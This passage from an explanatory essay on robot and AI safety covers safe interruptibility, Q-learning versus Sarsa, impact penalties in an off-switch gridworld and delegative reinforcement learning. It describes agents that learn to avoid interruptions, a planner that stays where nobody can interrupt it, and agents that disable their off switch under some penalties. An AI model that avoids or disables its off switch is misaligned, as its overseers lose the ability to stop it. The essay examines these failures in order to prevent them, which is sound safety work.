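An exit is of little use if the robot has learned to prevent people from triggering it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes how a robot could learn this by accident. A warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in. If those trips earn nothing, going outside is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Its designers wanted it to fetch boxes, but it treated the interruptions as part of the task.

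Their solution is to interrupt the robot by temporarily replacing its policy, instead of doing something to it from outside. An interruption scheme has three parts:

- a function I, which gives the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, for example because somebody has pressed a button or the robot is at the edge of a cliff
- a number θ between 0 and 1, which limits how reliably the robot obeys
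- an interruption policy, which chooses the robot's actions during the interruption.

At each step, the robot follows the interruption policy with probability θ · I and its own policy otherwise. The designers choose which signals can trigger an interruption, such as a digitally signed message, so not just anyone can interrupt the robot.

An agent is safely interruptible if, however often people have interrupted it, its own policy still approaches the one that would be best without further interruptions. It then has no reason to seek or avoid interruptions. The definition has to hold for any interruption policy. Orseau and Armstrong give stepping away from the cliff and stopping all motion as examples, but the definition equally allows a harmful policy, such as dropping the pot on the cook's foot.

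The designer is therefore free to choose any interruption policy, including a backup controller. In the kitchen example, the controller could measure how much of the pot's weight the cook is carrying and use that to decide how the robot should end the task.

### Why Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa does not

Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. Q-learning, the method in Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, moves its estimate of an action's value towards

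r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The maximum means that the estimate assumes the agent will take the best available action next, even if an interruption then makes it do something else. A related method called Sarsa uses

r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next. If that action came from the interruption policy, its low value counts against the step that led to it.

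If we ignore the discount factor γ, a Q-learning robot in the warehouse values a trip outside at 1 and keeps going out to fetch boxes, while a Sarsa robot values it at 0.5 and stays indoors. This assumes that the interruption policy drives the robot back inside. If a person carries it in instead, the interruption changes the robot's environment rather than its choice of action, and Q-learning would learn from it too.

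Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change to its update, which during an interruption uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one it was forced to take. They also prove that an idealised agent, which no computer could run, can be safely interruptible while learning to act well in every deterministic environment that a program could simulate. High intelligence therefore does not by itself make an agent resist interruption.

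A perfect planner can still resist interruption if it takes the interruptions into account when maximizing its reward. In the proof, an agent can stay in one place for 0.9 points a step, or move to another that pays 1 but where people may force it to take a worthless action. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, staying is worth 1.8. Moving is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 if people interrupt at least half the time, so the planner stays where nobody will interrupt it.

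These results come with conditions that matter for a robot. While it is still learning, it must sometimes ignore the button, because constant interruptions could stop it from ever trying some actions. One schedule that works is

θ(s) = 1 − c/√n(s)

where n(s) is the number of visits to state s and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the robot ignores the button completely on its first visit to a state and obeys with a probability of 90% per step by the hundredth. Unfamiliar states are where people are most likely to need the button. Setting c to 0.01 raises the first figure to 99%, but the robot then explores more slowly. Engineers can avoid the compromise by finishing the training first, since a robot that has already learned the best policy can obey every time.

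The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other, which it can't do once it has spilled the soup. Orseau and Armstrong do not know whether every learning algorithm can easily be made safely interruptible, and they name policy search as a doubtful case. PPO, which engineers often use to train walking robots, is a policy-search method.

They also assume that the designers have written the right reward function. If the supervisor keeps stopping handovers because the cooks dislike them, a safely interruptible robot learns nothing from this and keeps offering soup until somebody changes the reward.

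An agent that plans as if nobody will interrupt it also has no reason to make interruptions go well. It may carry the pot over the cook's feet when it could have carried it over the counter. A safety filter could prevent this by keeping the arm in states from which an approved exit works. Orseau and Armstrong raise the related case of a robot that is switched off at 2 a.m. every night. They would want the robot to put its work in order beforehand without trying to prevent the shutdown, and they think this may need a completely different solution.

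### An off switch in a gridworld

An impact penalty might also discourage an agent from disabling its off switch, since doing so changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where the agent is switched off before it reaches its goal unless it disables the switch first. They compared the starting-state baseline with the plain inaction baseline.

| What the penalty measures | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline |
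|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of returning to the baseline state | leaves the switch alone | leaves the switch alone |
| Relative reachability, losses only | leaves the switch alone | disables it |
| Relative reachability, all differences | leaves the switch alone | leaves the switch alone |
| Attainable utility, losses only | leaves the switch alone | disables it |
| Attainable utility, all differences | leaves the switch alone | leaves the switch alone |

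The two failures follow from the penalty formula. If the agent does nothing, somebody switches it off and it can achieve nothing more, so that outcome has a value of 0. If it disables the switch, it keeps its options, which might be worth 8. A penalty on losses alone is max(0 − 8, 0) = 0, while a penalty on all differences is |0 − 8| = 8. Staying switched on counts as a gain, which only the second penalty covers. The starting-state baseline probably works because disabling the switch is irreversible, but the same baseline made an agent take a customer's sushi.

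The car on the winding road had the opposite problem, since the agent preferred to crash when the penalty counted all differences from the noop. A designer who uses a noop must therefore choose between a penalty that can reward crashing and one that can reward disabling the off switch. Using a backup such as pulling over as the reference might remove the need to choose, but Krakovna and colleagues did not test this with the off switch. They also warn that penalising gains can stop an agent from making changes that people want.

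The pattern in the table did not hold in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck instead of reaching the end of the episode. An agent's incentive to resist interruption can therefore depend on what the fallback does, so engineers who change the fallback should test for resistance again.

### Handing control to a person

A robot can also give up control without being interrupted. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed a theory of this called delegative reinforcement learning. MIRI's *New paper* (2019) explains that the agent occasionally lets an outside advisor choose an action. This allows Kosoy to prove a limit on how much reward the agent loses while learning, even in a world with traps, which are mistakes it can never undo. Most such proofs assume that the world has no traps or regularly resets. Spilled soup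 is a trap in this sense, so a robot that asks before lifting the pot has an advantage over one that has to learn by spilling it.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* reports that Kosoy later suggested comparing an agent with the expected performance of one that delegates every decision to the human. An agent that scores below this baseline does worse than the person would have done alone. The paper describes the baseline as closely related to its own threshold, the value people would get with no agent deployed.

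For a robot, these two standards can be very different. With no robot in the kitchen, the cook carries the pot, but with a robot that always delegates, the cook has to steer the arm with a joystick and may well spill the soup. A learned controller could easily do better than the cook with the joystick and still be worse than having no robot.

The reference value also depends on which decisions the person receives. Nobody can choose the torque in each joint fast enough to balance a humanoid, so a humanoid that delegated those choices would fall, as it does when the power goes off. If the person only chooses between walking, standing and sitting, delegation can work because a balance controller is still running underneath, so the person takes over the task but the fallback is still software.

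Time limits delegation even when the decision is simple. Or calculates the clearance that a warehouse robot needs in order to stop:

vτ + v²/2a + m

To stop safely, a robot needs a clear distance of vτ + v²/(2a) + m, where v is its speed, τ is the delay before it brakes, a is its deceleration and m is a safety margin. At 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres, it needs 0.95 metres. If it keeps moving while a person takes two more seconds to decide, it needs 3.35 metres. In an aisle with one metre of clear floor, the robot therefore has to brake before it asks the person to decide.

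Robotaxis that wait in traffic for remote confirmation have the same difficulty, but for minutes instead of seconds. A kitchen arm bolted to the floor has less trouble, because it can usually hold the pot still while somebody decides. But if the cook's fingers are caught against the hot metal, even two seconds is too long, and the arm needs a way to free them without waiting for approval.
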